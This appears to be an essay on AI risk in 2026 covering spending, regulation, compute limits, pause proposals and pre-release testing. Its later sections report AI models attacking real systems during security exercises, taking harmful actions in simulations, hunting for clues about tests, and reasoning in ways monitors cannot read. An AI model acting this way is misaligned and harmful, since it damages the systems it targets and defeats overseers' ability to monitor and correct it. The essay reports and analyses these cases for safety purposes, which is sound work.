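Concorde failed because it cost too much to fly, and AI is expensive too. By Bloomberg's count, five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, most of it related to data centres. The construction has pushed two of them, Alphabet and Meta, into negative free cash flow, so they are spending more than their businesses bring in. Investors could lose a lot of money if customers do not eventually pay enough to cover this spending.

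Customers are buying AI, however. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. That rate cannot last, since three more years of it would multiply revenue by 512, and revenue growth doesn't show that the companies are profitable. But Concorde never had demand like this, even with taxpayers covering its development.

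A crash would probably slow AI without stopping it. Many internet and telecoms companies failed after 2000, but the cables they had laid stayed in the ground, and other companies later used them cheaply. AI chips go out of date much faster than cables, but the data centres would remain, as would every model that people had already downloaded. By Tadepalli's formula, halving the computing power for research would slow progress by only about 27%. The real slowdown would be larger, because companies would also lay off researchers and have less computing power for the agents that help with research.

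Weak sales of supersonic airliners were enough to protect the ozone layer. A financial crash might not protect against AI in the same way, because a single company with money left could still train a dangerous model.

### Laws and promises

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI. Since August 2026, its Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after the break-ins. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests.

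The US Congress has passed nothing comparable. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it has not become law. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, based on a proposal called the Frontier Act. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not find it clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

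Company promises have been easy to change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other companies did not, though its leaders now want companies to slow down together. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks because of concern about AI improving itself. This is some evidence that a company will give up time in a race, but nothing obliges Anthropic to delay again.

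Another difficulty is deciding what to limit. The ozone treaty could count tonnes of CFCs, but AI has no equally good unit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss ignores the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Faisal gives the figures:

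| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Score on a general index of ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan would combine a score for ability, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

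Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations misses some capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident unregulated. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. It expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most competitors', which makes the recommendation more credible.

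### Whether stronger restraint could work

The most ambitious proposal is an international halt to large AI training runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using existing AI. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

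CFCs were easier to restrict because a few companies made most of them. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, which should also make a halt easier. But Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total, so stopping them would still leave many chips for others to use. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

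The makers of CFCs also had something else to sell. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent is the models they already have. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies cap the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable, perhaps at 15%, and use the rest for things like serving customers and safety research. In its example of a company today, that share is 64%. By Tadepalli's formula, cutting it to 15% would roughly halve the speed of progress. Companies could keep earning money from existing models, which makes a cap much easier to accept than a ban. But a company that slowed down alone would soon lose customers to one with a better model. Larsen and Dean expect the cap to delay runaway progress by about a year, which they think would most likely not be enough.

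Any agreement also needs a way to detect violations. Inspectors could track AI chips, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, which is harder to monitor than chips because it can be done on a whiteboard.

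Kaplan's disclosure makes this problem more urgent. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) calls it bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large computer clusters, since smaller ones may already be enough for dangerous work. Another user replied that the disclosure covers most but not all of the models Anthropic released, so the best ones may have needed larger clusters. That correction is fair, but it delays the problem only a little if algorithms keep improving.

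Inspectors would also need to see what companies do with their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) acknowledges that its basic scheme of audited reports could not reliably verify a slowdown. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company with a 15% cap could secretly use 21%.

Today outsiders see much less than this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access like that of its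 own risk assessors. This would be a large improvement if other companies did the same, but the evaluators would still need the company's invitation, unlike nuclear inspectors, whose access is based on a treaty.

### Finding faults before release

AI developers test their models before release, as programmers did with Y2K repairs, but Anthropic says that its tests gave no warning of the faults behind the 2026 break-ins. The tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. Anthropic has now added one, but the next fault may appear in another situation that nobody thought to test.

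There is good evidence that training can reduce a fault once developers know about it. When Anthropic recreated the worst incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real one. Biased reasoning has also become less common across Anthropic's released models, and adding exercises designed to teach better behaviour reduced it further.

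Developers can also add safeguards around a model that still has faults. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which watch a model as it works and can block its actions, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also reports that an automated system for finding ways past its weapons safeguards met its target of doing at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic finished this work almost three months early.

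Another kind of monitor reads a model's written reasoning afterwards. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept describing the targets as simulated in its reasoning. Written reasoning may become even less useful for monitoring. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

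Interpretability research tries to avoid this problem by examining the calculations inside a model. Anthropic's team once aimed mainly to explain fully how models work, but over the past year it has moved towards tools that can help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by 2025, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already uses some of these tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

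Even judging how well a company has done is difficult. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the argument relied on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Remediation is therefore working in the sense that developers find faults, train models to behave better and add monitors. But Y2K programmers could correct most of the faults they had missed after those faults caused failures. If an AI system were capable enough to prevent people from correcting it, it might be too late to repair a fault that appeared only after release.

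### What relying on luck would mean

Luck already played some part in 2026. One of Anthropic's research models stopped attacking a real system after identifying it as real. When Anthropic reran the test from different points, the model usually continued the attack. OpenAI was lucky that its agents were looking for clues about a test, because people can recover from that kind of attack more easily than from one meant to destroy things.

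Relying on luck would get harder as people use more agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the amount of agent work the world's chips can handle grew 4.6-fold in a year. If use grew as fast and the rate of serious incidents per unit of work stayed the same, there would be about 97 times as many incidents after three years. If the rate fell each year by the same proportion as the drop from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation, there would still be about five times as many. These are rough figures, and developers may improve faster than that, but the rate would have to fall as fast as use grows to keep the total from rising.

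The incidents were arguably lucky, because they exposed real faults while the damage was still small. Afterwards, Anthropic isolated its test systems more tightly and improved its monitoring. The ozone hole similarly alarmed people before the worst of the harm. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, agrees that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning but wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". Companies are still finding incidents when they search their records, so that may be too pessimistic. But METR could reconstruct the attack largely because the agents had left so many messages and so much written reasoning, and future agents may leave less.
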